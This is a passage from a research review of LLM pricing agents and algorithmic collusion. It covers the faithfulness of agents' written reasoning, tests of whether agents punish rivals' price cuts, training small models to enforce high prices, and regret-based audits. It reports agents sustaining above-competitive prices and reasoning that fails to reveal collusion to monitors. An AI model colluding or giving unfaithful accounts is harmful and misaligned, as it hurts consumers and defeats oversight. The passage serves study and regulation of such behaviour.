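Searching for single words can mislead as well. The word "punish" appeared 48 times in 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders that were not instructed to punish, and each time it referred to the market's response to an order. For example, GPT-5.4-nano wrote that larger buys "were punished" by a higher price.

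### Whether written reasoning is faithful

AI researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) summarises several studies which found that explanations often aren't faithful. It reports that Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models cite features they didn't rely on. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into questions and found that reasoning models mentioned using them less than 20% of the time. A pricing agent could likewise set a price out of habit, or because of a number in its prompt, and explain it as concern about a price war.

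Lee and Park looked for such mismatches in the standard market with nine language models. The agents set prices for 300 periods, reasoning step by step before each one. A separate LLM read the reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as that the competitor's price affects the agent's own. Lee and Park then ran statistical tests on the market data to find which variables helped to predict which others, and scored how well the results agreed with the LLM's list.

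They also measured a gap in intent by comparing the models' reasoning with their prices. They labelled each period's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They then labelled the price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if it was close, and compared how often each label occurred in the reasoning and in the prices. The table shows results for four of the models in two-firm markets. The collusion score is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

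| Model | Collusion score | Agreement on causes (1 = full) | Gap in intent (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

GPT-5's reasoning agreed best with the causes found in the market data, but it still kept its profits above the Nash level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits of the nine models and one of the lower scores for agreement on causes, but the general tone of its reasoning matched its prices well. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. They found no significant relationship between the collusion score and agreement on causes, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

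The study's collusion scores are rough because the profit benchmarks in its appendix don't fit its own demand formula, though this doesn't affect the models' ranking. The gap in intent compares totals across periods, so an agent that wrote cooperatively in one half of the periods and priced cooperatively in the other half would appear perfectly consistent. Two agents that both held the monopoly price would count as neutral, because neither priced above or below the other.

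Faithful reasoning may also score low for agreement on causes, because statistical tests of this kind need prices to change. In a three-firm market that Lee and Park show, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 periods and stayed there. If every agent holds its price because it expects retaliation, the record contains no price cuts or responses to them, and an agent that truthfully wrote that it was watching its rivals would seem to be wrong.

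Most importantly, Lee and Park compare reasoning with behaviour without changing either. Their results show how far the two agree, but not whether the reasoning drove the price. Implantation comes closer to showing that, despite its flaws.

### Asking agents what they expect

Researchers could also ask an agent what its rival would do after a price cut, then check whether the agent's price makes sense given the answer. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and the agent says its rival would not react to a cut. If the agent still charges 1.80, either it doesn't act on its stated belief or it hasn't worked out that 1.61 would earn more.

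Fish and colleagues considered asking their agents to describe how they would act in different situations, but decided against it because Manning, Zhu and Horton had found in 2024 that LLMs did this unreliably. That finding is about models describing their own behaviour, and predicting a rival's may be easier.

Even a correct forecast may not guide the agent's choice. In Akata and colleagues' coordination game, GPT-4 acted on its correct forecasts only when the researchers asked for them before each move. Similarly, a pricing agent that predicts a price war when asked for a forecast might then keep its price higher than an agent that wasn't asked. A study that asks agents for forecasts would therefore need a second group that sets prices without being asked.

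## Whether the agents punish a rival that cuts its price

Two firms can both keep their prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, even though neither would. These high prices are fragile, because an experiment, a new model or a bolder prompt could lead either firm to cut its price and discover the mistake. If the agents do retaliate, the price cut loses money, and the firm has a reason to go back to the high price.

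Several models wrote about price wars in their notes but never engaged in one, so an agent's notes don't show whether it would retaliate. Researchers have looked for retaliation first in the price records of ordinary runs, and then in copies of a market where they forced one firm to cut its price.

### Looking for retaliation in past prices

Fish and colleagues started with the price records of their GPT-4 markets. For each prompt, they fitted this equation:

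own price = c + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price + error

Each firm in each run has its own constant c, so the estimates reflect changes within a run and not differences between cheap and expensive markets. A positive δ means the agent charges less after its rival charged less. A positive γ means the agent's own price moves slowly, so a reaction fades over several periods instead of ending at once. The estimates use data from periods 101 to 300, when every agent could see a full 100 periods of history.

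Garra, who repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1, prints both sets of estimates side by side.

| Model and prompt | Own last price (γ) | Rival's last price (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

The GPT-4 estimate for the rival's price is significant at the 5% level under P1 but only at the 10% level under P2. Fish and colleagues say these results are consistent with a reward-punishment scheme whose responses fade over several periods. They add that the scheme is steeper under P1, the prompt that led to higher prices and more concern about price wars.

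Even if the estimates measure punishment, the punishment is very mild. Suppose two P1 agents are charging 1.80, and one cuts its price to 1.61 for one period and then returns to 1.80. By the P1 estimates, its rival charges 2.0 cents less in the next period and 0.9 cents less in the one after, with the reduction shrinking towards zero. The firm that cut its price earns an extra 3.7 and then loses about 2 in total, so the cut is still profitable. By the P2 estimates, the later loss is only about 0.3. But the estimates average over price changes of every size, so an agent could ignore a one-cent change and still react sharply to a large cut.

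### Firms that never punish also follow price cuts

More seriously, a positive δ doesn't have to mean punishment. In the standard market, a firm that counts only current profit would charge 1.62 against a rival at 1.81. If the rival cuts its price by 10%, to 1.63, the firm's best price falls to 1.54. The firm lowers its price by 7.7 cents, about 0.43 of the rival's 18-cent cut, only because that now earns more. If two firms behaved like this, each responding to the other's last price, the regression would give a δ of roughly 0.4, about four times the estimate for GPT-4 under P1.

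Tran and Yu found the same problem with an actual language model. They ran gpt-oss-20b in Fish and colleagues' set-up, but told it to consider only current profit. Its estimated δ was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4 under P1, although an agent with this goal has no reason to deter rivals from cutting prices.

The regression would also miss a cartel that works perfectly, because prices that never change leave nothing to estimate.

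The DeepSeek estimates also don't fit the punishment explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents followed their rival's price more closely under P2 than under P1, although fewer than a third of the P2 markets ended above the Nash price, so most P2 agents had no high price to protect. When Garra instead used periods 2 to 150, while prices were still settling, both estimates were much larger, but the estimate was again higher for P2 (0.53) than for P1 (0.33). The two firms in each market seem to have been converging on similar prices. Some may also have been punishing each other, but the regression can't separate punishment from convergence.

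### What happened when a regulator or a third seller stepped in

Garra mainly wanted to bring the prices down. Besides the warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market, Garra tried two measures that changed the agents' profits.

The first was a penalty modelled on work by the economist Joseph Harrington about how cartels set prices when an authority might catch them. Each firm accumulates damages in proportion to its sales and to how far its price exceeds the Nash price, with older overcharges counting for less. The program multiplies the damages by a detection probability, which rises when the average price stays high, and subtracts the result from the firm's profit. The agents get no information about the penalty except the lower profits that high prices earn.

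With these settings, two firms that charged 1.80 for a long time would each earn 32.7 before the penalty and about 23.9 after it, not much more than the Nash profit of 22.3. Moderate overcharging would still be clearly more profitable than Nash pricing, since at 1.65 each firm would keep about 26.9 after the penalty.

The second measure added a third seller that drew its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52 in each period, whatever the other two did. Adding this seller lowers the Nash price for the two LLM agents from 1.47 to 1.39. The table shows the average prices over the last 50 periods and the estimates of δ, from seven runs for each prompt and measure.

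| Measure | P1 price | P1 estimate of δ | P2 price | P2 estimate of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.169 | 1.398 | 0.421 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.221 | 1.453 | 0.217 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 0.434 | 1.432 | 0.181 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 0.022 | 1.290 | 0.138 |

The hidden penalty brought P1 prices close to the Nash level, yet the P1 agents then appeared to follow their rival more than twice as closely as before. If δ measured the punishment that keeps prices high, it probably would not rise as the high prices disappeared. The estimates are imprecise because they come from only seven runs. Garra also warns against reading a positive δ as punishment here, and suggests that both firms may simply have been adjusting around a lower price.

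The penalty doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations of high prices. A strategic agent would charge less because holding a high price had become less valuable. An agent that merely picked the price with the best recorded profit would also charge less, because the penalty had reduced those profits.

The third seller had the largest effect on prices. It drew its prices at random, so no threat could influence it. Among P1 agents, the link between the two LLM firms' prices almost disappeared, so the third seller may have broken up their coordination. But it also led both firms into the new error of charging less than the Nash price for their new market, and each could have earned more by charging more.

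Mentions of a price war per market fell from about 38 to 11 with the third seller, barely changed with the warning (36), and rose with the hidden penalty (48). Garra reports that all three measures reduced talk of price wars, but its baseline count comes from 42 markets and each of the other counts from only 14.

### Forcing one agent to cut its price

Researchers can test how an agent responds to a price cut by making its rival cut its price. Economists have done this with Q-learning agents, whose tables determine their next price exactly. The test is harder with an LLM because the same prompt can produce different prices, so the agent's price might fall after the rival's cut just by chance.

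Tran and Yu deal with this by letting a market run for a while and then duplicating it, including the price record, both agents' notes and the random numbers that determine how each model picks its words. In one copy, they replace one firm's price with a lower one for a single period, and they leave the other copy unchanged. As long as the prompts in the two copies are identical, the shared random numbers should make the models reply identically, so any later difference between the copies comes from the cut.

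Suppose both firms are charging 1.81 and the researchers make one of them charge 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy with the cut and 1.81 in the untouched copy, the rival has matched the whole cut and its response is 1. If it ignores the cut, its response is 0. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that of a seller maximising current profit, which is between 0.29 and 0.44 depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

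The pairing isn't perfect. When Tran and Yu duplicated markets without cutting the price in either copy, the open-weight models they ran on their own servers gave the same answer in both copies 94–98% of the time. OpenAI's models, which run on the company's servers and don't reliably reuse the same random numbers, did so 23–45% of the time. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but shouldn't bias them.

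They also checked whether the test would detect an agent that did punish, and whether it would wrongly flag one that had no reason to. For the first check, they told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut by charging the Nash price for one period. If its rival cuts from 1.925 to the most profitable price, 1.66, an agent that obeys should lower its own price by about 1.72 times the cut, and they measured exactly that response. For the second check, they ran agents told that only current profit counts.

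| Agent | Response per unit of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 1.72 | No |
| Q-learning agents | 1.30 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B, not told to punish | 0.09 | Yes |

The cut was 10% for GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b. For the others, it went to the price that maximised current profit.

### GPT-5.2 matches cuts but seldom holds a high price

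When a rival cut its price, GPT-5.2 cut its own by 1.01 times as much (95% interval ±0.11). A seller that cared only about current profit would have cut its price by 0.37 times as much. Several of the rival's cuts came from the same market and so aren't independent, but the lower end of the interval is still 0.77 if each market counts as one observation. Copies of GPT-5.2 that had to maximise current profit didn't respond like this, which is hard to explain if the model simply copies the last price in its record.

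It's less clear how much money the cuts lost. A cut from 1.81 to 1.63 earns the first firm an extra 3.9 in the first period. If the rival matches the cut in the next period while the first firm returns to 1.81, the first firm loses 9.8. If the rival lowers its price by only 0.43 times as much, the loss is 4.2, which is still more than the initial gain, so even a rival that isn't trying to punish can make a brief cut unprofitable. GPT-5.2's answers are noisy, which makes these cases hard to tell apart by profit alone, so Tran and Yu base their verdict on how far GPT-5.2 lowered its price.

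A firm that matches cuts this reliably could sustain a cartel, yet only two of the eight GPT-5.2 markets reached cartel-like prices. If both firms charge 1.50, matching discourages cuts from 1.50 but does nothing to raise the price. If both drift down from a higher price, matching can speed up the fall. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can defend a high price, but not how it reaches one.

GPT-5.2's profits looked more collusive in the February 2026 runs by Fish and colleagues than in the other study, although both used the same prompt and the same high reasoning effort. The two studies differ in length and sample size.

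| | Fish and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 21 | 8 |
| Periods in each market | 300 | 100 |
| Periods averaged | 251–300 | 51–100 |
| Mean price index | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Mean profit (0 = Nash, 1 = monopoly) | 0.43 | 0.27 |

One market with prices far above the monopoly level raises Tran and Yu's mean price index but lowers their mean profit. The larger study's average profit doesn't show that its agents would have punished a price cut. The safest conclusion is that GPT-5.2 can retaliate and sometimes sustains high prices, but that the two don't always occur together.

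Tran and Yu later retested the two cartel-like markets. This was a sensible choice because a threat matters most where prices are high, but they made it after seeing the results. They also can't say whether GPT-5.2's retaliation comes from the model itself or from the notes it keeps. Greater reasoning effort alone doesn't explain it, since gpt-oss-20b didn't punish price cuts at the same "high" reasoning setting.

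None of these studies forced a rival to cut its price against GPT-4, the model behind most of the original evidence. The case that GPT-4 retaliates still rests on the regression, which gave a larger coefficient for a model with no reason to retaliate.

### Most other models don't punish

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted models that punished price cuts in Tran and Yu's pricing game. Of the other eight, only Qwen3-32B responded to cuts by lowering its own price more than was profitable, apparently because it copied its rival. gpt-oss-20b lowered its price less than was profitable, and Qwen3-8B mostly ignored the cut.

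These models had less reason to punish than the comparison suggests. The two gpt-oss models already priced near the Nash level. Some of the others charged so far above the monopoly price that they earned less than ordinary competitors would, so they had nothing to gain by defending their high prices.

The same applies to the trading experiment, in which restrained orders take the place of high prices. Tran and Yu ran 24 tests on traders that could see each other's orders, and none showed a significant response to an aggressive order. A typical test could have detected a response less than a fifth as strong as that of traders told to punish. But the uninstructed traders earned no more than the competitive profit, so they had no cartel to protect either. Even traders told to punish barely responded to actual cheating when they could see only the total of all orders, and they reacted to random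 swings in that total. Finding no punishment is therefore informative only if the rival could see what happened.

All these tests used deviations that lasted one period. An agent that forgives a single cut and retaliates only if the rival keeps undercutting would appear not to punish. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an LLM agent kept its high price through about 200 periods of undercutting before abandoning it. A one-period test could not have predicted when that would happen.

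### Teaching a model to price

All the models discussed so far responded to a prompt without any training on the market. Tran and Yu also trained small open-weight models through repeated play, which let them control what each model experienced. They mostly used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, and a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

GRPO here trains the model on groups of eight plays of the same 16-period session. For each price the model charged, the program adds up the profit from then on, with a discount factor of 0.9, and compares it with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to choose prices that did better than average and less likely to choose those that did worse. If all eight sessions earn the same, there is no difference for the model to learn from.

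Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged over $7 for a product that costs $1, earned about an eighth of the Nash profit, and ignored its rival. What it learned depended on the rival it trained against. The table shows how two copies of each trained model behaved when they met. (For the cheating rival, it gives the first of nine training runs.)

| Rival in training | Price | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the cheat's profit |
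|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −1.8 |
| One that copies its last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +8.7 |
| One that keeps cheating | 2.00 | 1.00 | −4.0 |

The effect on profit covers nine periods, with later periods counting slightly less.

The model that trained against itself adopted a fixed rule of charging about 50 cents more than cost. That happens to be close to the Nash price, so cutting the price loses money even though the rival doesn't react. The model still added 50 cents when every price and cost was ten times as large, although a competitive seller would have added $4.73. Its copy never systematically cheated during training, so the model had no occasion to learn about punishment.

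The second model played against a rival that copied its last price, a pricing version of tit-for-tat. If the model cut its price, it won extra customers for one period, and then the rival matched the cut. The model learned to keep its price high. When it was trained against the same rival to maximise only current profit, it moved to the Nash price, so its high price depended on giving weight to future profit.

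The third model faced a rival scripted to charge the monopoly price of 1.925 but, from the third period on, to cut its price by 10–25% in about half the periods. The model learned to match the cuts because this immediately earned it more, whether or not the rival cut its price again. For example, after the rival had cut its price to 1.64, the model would earn 41.1 by charging 1.64 if the rival returned to 1.925, compared with 33.75 by charging 1.925. If the rival charged 1.64 again, the model would earn 28.6 by matching it and 19.0 by charging 1.925. Matching didn't stop the rival from cutting its price.

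So the model had learned to take advantage of a cheat. When it met a copy of itself, the same habit became enforcement in Tran and Yu's sense, because each copy's rival followed its price cuts. This is weak evidence of strategic understanding, because the copies also followed a 10% price increase in full, which suggests that they generally copy the rival's price.

### Equal profits, different responses

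The second and third models show the same prices and profits in ordinary play. Two copies of either charge $2.00, twice the cost, in nearly every period and earn about 1.5 times the Nash profit. The two models respond differently to a price cut, but no cut ever happens in ordinary play.

The difference comes from what each model encountered in training. The rival that copied prices never cut first, so the second model never had to respond to a cut. Training rewarded it for not cutting its own price, but did not change how it responded to other firms' cuts. The third model had to respond to cuts in almost every session.

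Tran and Yu put an agent that was deterred from cutting its price in the same market as one that was not. Both charged $2.00. When Tran and Yu forced the deterred agent to cut its price by 10%, the other agent matched the full cut, and the deterred agent lost money by cutting. When they forced the other agent to cut, the deterred agent did not respond, and the cut was profitable. A regulator would see the same price and profit at both firms, even though only one was deterring the other from cutting its price.

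Even where the agents punished price cuts, the punishment was weak. At $2.00, both firms charge slightly more than the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, so a small cut that the rival matches brings both closer to it. Cuts of 2% and 5% were therefore profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money in all the pairs that held a high price. A 10% cut was close to break-even. If the rival copies it while the first firm returns to $2.00, the first firm gains 8.8 in the first period and loses 9.7 in the next. After that, each firm may keep copying the other's last price, and so take turns being the cheaper one. Whether the cut is profitable then depends on how long this continues and how much the first firm values later profit.

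Small differences between training runs therefore changed the conclusion about whether the agents punish price cuts. Tran and Yu repeated the training with different random starting points and with other models. In the table, a price is high if its index is at least 0.5, and enforced if a 10% cut also loses money because the rival follows it.

| Model or method | Rival in training | Runs | High price between copies | High price enforced |
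|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Copies its last price | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Cheats | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with PPO, another training method | Cheats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Cheats | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cheats | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Q-learning | Cheats | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Two of the four enforcing Qwen3-0.6B pairs only just met the standard. With nine runs, the true share of pairs that enforce could be from 14% to 79%. In the two runs without a high price, the copies ended up pricing at or below cost in many or all of their sessions, although in training these models had priced and responded much like the others.

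One of the Qwen3-4B runs is the clearest example of enforcement without a high price. Its copies matched cuts in full and kept matching them, but they started near the Nash price and stayed there. When Tran and Yu held both firms at $2.00 for eight periods and then forced a cut, the copies matched that cut too, so the rule works at any price. GPT-5.2 also matched cuts in some markets where prices were low.

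Ordinary play between copies does not maintain the threat to punish price cuts either. Tran and Yu took the first Qwen3-0.6B model that had learned to match a rival's price cut and trained it for another 50 rounds against itself. The copies continued to charge $2.00, but their response to a cut faded sooner, and a 10% cut became slightly profitable. As long as neither copy cuts its price, training never rewards an agent for being ready to respond.

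### The price war that the models didn't find

In training, the cheating rival stopped cheating for ten periods if the model answered a cut with a price at least 10 cents below both the Nash price and the rival's own. Cartel theory describes this kind of costly punishment. The punishment cost the model about 6 in lost profit, but early in a session it would have earned the model about 22 more overall than matching the cut.

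None of the language models learned to answer a price cut with a price war without help, because they almost never tried it. The delay before the reward wasn't the obstacle, since the training method would have credited a war with the later profits. In each of the nine Qwen3-0.6B runs, only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 responses to a cut were price wars. A model could match a cut by repeating a number in the prompt, but the price needed for a war wasn't there. Tran and Yu then added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt. That price was low enough to count as a war, but most of the trained models charged it from the first period, so they were copying the number rather than punishing a cut.

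This is a failure to explore, and it leads to less punishment and more undercutting. A model's failure to optimise can therefore weaken a cartel as well as create high prices. Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model began to start price wars on its own, in 30–58% of its responses by the end, and the rival cheated less. But when copies of these models met at $2.00, those from three of the four runs only matched a 10% cut, and the cut was profitable. These models had learned to fight price wars in the particular situations where they had practised them, such as after a cut from exactly the monopoly price or in the first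 few periods of a session. Copies from the remaining run fought at $2.00 as well, and every size of cut that the researchers tried against them lost money.

These models were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and were trained briefly. Larger models might generalise better, but size alone didn't make models more likely to punish a price cut. In the same market, untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters started a price war after a rival cut its price in two of 31,543 responses.

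## High prices without threats or mistakes

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) argue that competing algorithms can keep prices high without making threats or failing to optimise. They describe two sellers whose prices stay near the monopoly level, although one never reacts to its rival and neither could earn noticeably more by switching to another algorithm. Economists usually trace high prices among competing algorithms to either threats or a failure to optimise. If those were the only causes, a regulator could restore competition by banning algorithms that make threats, because sellers that optimised would then undercut each other.

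### A seller that learns and a seller that never reacts

In their main model, the sellers offer identical products with no production costs, and the customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to $1. If the sellers charge the same price, they split the sale. When prices are in whole cents, the competitive price is at most 2 cents, and the monopoly price is $1.

The first seller, the learner, commits to an algorithm. The second, the optimiser, then chooses a policy to suit the market that algorithm creates. From then on, both set prices simultaneously in every period.

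The learner must use a no-regret algorithm. Regret measures how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, with the rival's prices left as they were:

average regret = (profit from the best constant price − actual profit) / number of periods

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that this average shrinks to zero, or below, over a long enough run, whatever the rival does.

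Suppose the optimiser tosses a coin every period and charges $1.00 on heads and 50 cents on tails. The table shows what the learner can earn.

| Learner's price | When the learner sells | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | On heads | 49.5 cents |
| 50 cents | On heads, and half the time on tails | 37.5 cents |
| 49 cents | Always | 49 cents |
| 2 cents | Always | 2 cents |

The learner therefore settles at 99 cents. The optimiser sells only on tails and earns an average of 25 cents, so the customer pays an average of 74.5 cents.

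The coin flips don't depend on what the learner does, so they can't serve as a threat, and the learner has found its most profitable price. The optimiser isn't making a mistake either, because its dollar prices keep the learner's price high and it makes its money on the 50-cent ones. If it charged 98 cents every time against the learner's 99, it would earn 98 cents instead of 25, but only until the learner dropped to 97. If the optimiser kept undercutting, both would end up near the competitive price.

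The optimiser earns more than it would with a coin if it spreads its prices between about 37 cents and $1, with a lot of the probability near the top. With the right odds, the learner would earn about 37 cents at any price in that range, and a little extra probability at the top makes the highest price slightly better for it. Each seller then earns about 37 cents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best lottery for grids of up to 200 prices and found an average price of about 74% of the monopoly price.

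### What the theorem claims

"Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats" proves that if one seller uses any no-regret learner and the other earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random, both earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit in the long run. That share doesn't shrink as the price grid gets finer, even though the competitive price falls towards zero.

The proven share is small, only about 1% of the monopoly profit for the optimiser and far less for the learner. With prices in whole cents, an average price of 1 cent wouldn't exceed the competitive level. A direct calculation gives a more useful figure. If one seller picks any price from 1 cent to $1 with equal probability, the learner does best by charging 50 cents, and the random seller earns about 12.5 cents. Any optimiser that earns at least as much as the random seller must leave the average price at 12.5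 cents or more.

If the learner's algorithm meets a stricter standard, called no swap regret, the optimiser can do no better than to keep drawing its prices from one well-chosen lottery. The learner can do no better than to find the best reply to that lottery, which its algorithm does. The two algorithms are therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the firms choose them at the same time.

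This shows that high prices can have causes other than threats and mistakes. The optimiser still needs either foresight or luck. If it decides against charging 98 cents every time because it expects the learner to cut its price in response, it is acting on a forecast of its rival's reaction, as LLM agents do on the strategic view. But the reaction it expects is ordinary competition, and the learner would react that way even if it had no interest in deterring anyone.

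### Two kinds of regret

The regret defined above, which compares what a seller earned with what the best single price would have earned, is called external regret. Swap regret is a stricter measure. A seller has swap regret if, for any price it used, it would have earned more by charging some other price on all the occasions it used that one.

For example, suppose two sellers have identical products and no costs, and both repeat the same eight-period pattern of prices. In each cycle, they charge $8 once, $4 once, $2 twice and $1 four times, always matching each other's price and splitting sales equally. Each earns $10 per cycle. The table shows what one seller would have earned by instead charging a constant price just below $8, $4, $2 or $1.

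| Constant price | Periods with a sale | Profit per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| $7.99 | 1 | $7.99 |
| $3.99 | 2 | $7.98 |
| $1.99 | 4 | $7.96 |
| $0.99 | 8 | $7.92 |

No constant price beats $10, so neither seller has external regret. But whenever a seller charged $8 and earned $4, it could have charged $7.99 and earned almost twice as much, so its swap regret is positive.

The difference affects which prices can last. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses a similar pattern to prove that algorithms with no external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market with logit demand. In its simulations, however, a regret-minimising algorithm converged to the Nash price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that many common no-regret algorithms reach the competitive price when they face each other in the winner-takes-all market. Two no-regret learners can therefore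 sustain high prices, but this seems to require unusual algorithms.

When both sellers have no swap regret, even those patterns are impossible. According to Bichler and colleagues, each seller's average profit in a winner-takes-all market is then at most one step of the price grid. In the coin example, only the learner meets this standard. The optimiser earns 25 cents per period, but a constant price of 98 cents would have earned 98, so its regret is 73 cents per period.

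### What regret reveals about an agent

Regret calculations leave the rival's past prices unchanged, so regret can be the same for a mistaken agent and a strategic one. If both firms in the standard market always charge 1.925, each has a regret of 7.42 per period, the extra profit it would have earned by charging 1.66. The figure is the same whether the agent never discovered 1.66 or avoided it to prevent a price war.

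Low regret is good evidence against an optimisation failure, since it means the agent isn't overlooking a more profitable price given what its rival charged. But it is little help in detecting threats. Two firms at the Nash price have no regret, yet each might be ready to start a price war if the other charged less.

Another measure, policy regret, compares a seller's profit with what a different policy would have earned after the rival reacted to it. A patient firm that charges 1.925 because its rival would punish a cut forever has high ordinary regret but no policy regret. If the rival would never have reacted, the firm has high regret on both measures. Policy regret could separate strategy from error, but calculating it requires knowing how the rival would have responded. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso knew this for Q-learning agents, but nobody knows it for GPT-5.2.

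### Auditing prices by regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that regulators require every pricing algorithm to have low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. A seller would log each price, the units it sold and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The regulator wouldn't need the source code or any information about the rival's algorithm.

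The log doesn't show how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the audit estimates those sales from the algorithm's random choices. If the algorithm charges a certain price 10% of the time, the audit counts each sale at that price ten times. This works only if the algorithm charges every possible price at least some of the time. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax that requirement by assuming the highest regret consistent with the log. A competitive seller that never experiments may still fail the audit because its data can't prove that a lower price would have earned less.

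Both studies explain why external regret would be too lenient. In the 2024 study's example, one seller can tell which customers place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price its rival charges. It earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn at the best single price, so it has no external regret. But it could earn about 0.013 more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66, which counts as swap regret. The 2025 study shows that even without such private information, one seller can manipulate a common type of no-regret algorithm into charging high prices while both sellers keep their external regret low.

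Even an audit based on swap regret would miss some high prices. The regulator may not know a seller's true cost, so the seller passes if any plausible cost would make its regret low. In the standard market, a firm whose cost is 1.53 responds best to a rival's price of 1.925 by charging 1.925 too. A cartel with a true cost of 1 would pass if the regulator thought 1.53 was plausible. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers that charged high prices failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs precisely, but their regret looked low when the range of possible costs was wide. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

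*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes participants who coordinate through a shared random draw, while each participant's actions, taken alone, have the same distribution as under competition. Their swap regret was no higher than that of competitors with the same distribution. The scheme isn't stable, though, because repeated best responses lead the participants to ignore the shared draw.

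The audit also has false positives, since an agent that prices badly can fail it without colluding. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because sellers can easily switch to an algorithm that optimises.

### Whether a firm would choose a collusive agent

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that two particular kinds of algorithm can be best responses to each other. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, ask whether firms would choose collusive agents in practice, when they face an unfamiliar rival that can adapt and won't stay in the market for millions of periods.

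They first trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it did against a rival that exploited it as fully as possible. They then treated the choice of agent as a game in which each firm picks a type of policy and a speed of learning, and its payoff is the profit its agent earns against the other firm's agent.

After 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, profits in one equilibrium of this game were about 70% of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level. In another, where firms randomised among agents, they were about 50% of the way. Collusion could therefore persist when firms chose their agents rationally. But it largely disappeared when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, because the lower-cost firm did better with a competitive policy. Agents that started with pessimistic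 estimates of future profit also colluded less.

For the LLM version, Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini four prices to choose from, ranging from below the Nash price to the monopoly price. They varied the strategic advice in the prompt and the record of earlier play the agent saw, and tested six combinations against each other for 50 periods. Each combination's score is its average profit when the rival is equally likely to be any of the six, on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 100 is the monopoly profit.

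| Strategic advice | Earlier record | Score | Equilibrium choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | Against tit-for-tat | 36.8 | Yes |
| None | Against a Q-learning policy that colluded robustly | 25.6 | Yes |
| Do well even against a rival's best response | Against the same kind of Q-learning policy | 15.1 | No |
| Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | Against an LLM like itself | 14.5 | No |
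| None | None | 10.8 | No |
| Do well even against a rival's best response | Against an LLM like itself | 10.8 | No |

Both equilibrium choices earned close to the monopoly profit against themselves and against each other. If a firm expected its rival to use one of them, it would have had no reason to pick a competitive agent from the six. But the averages are imprecise, with margins of error of up to 5.4 points, and the researchers selected the six agents from a larger set of 24.

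These agents aren't good examples of collusion without threats. They often mentioned punishment in their notes, and most played much like a grim trigger strategy. The agent with a record of tit-for-tat was more forgiving and sometimes restored cooperation after a long spell of competition. Yet Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs. An agent might therefore deter its rival with a threat that a more calculating opponent wouldn't believe.

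The agent with no advice and no earlier record usually charged the competitive price unless it started from a high one. Fish and colleagues found high prices with GPT-4, which was no longer available to Luo and colleagues, who say they couldn't reproduce the result with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano or several Gemini Flash models. The price list may be part of the reason, since it excluded prices like the 2.31 that patient GPT-5-mini pairs charged in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

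### How far this applies to language models

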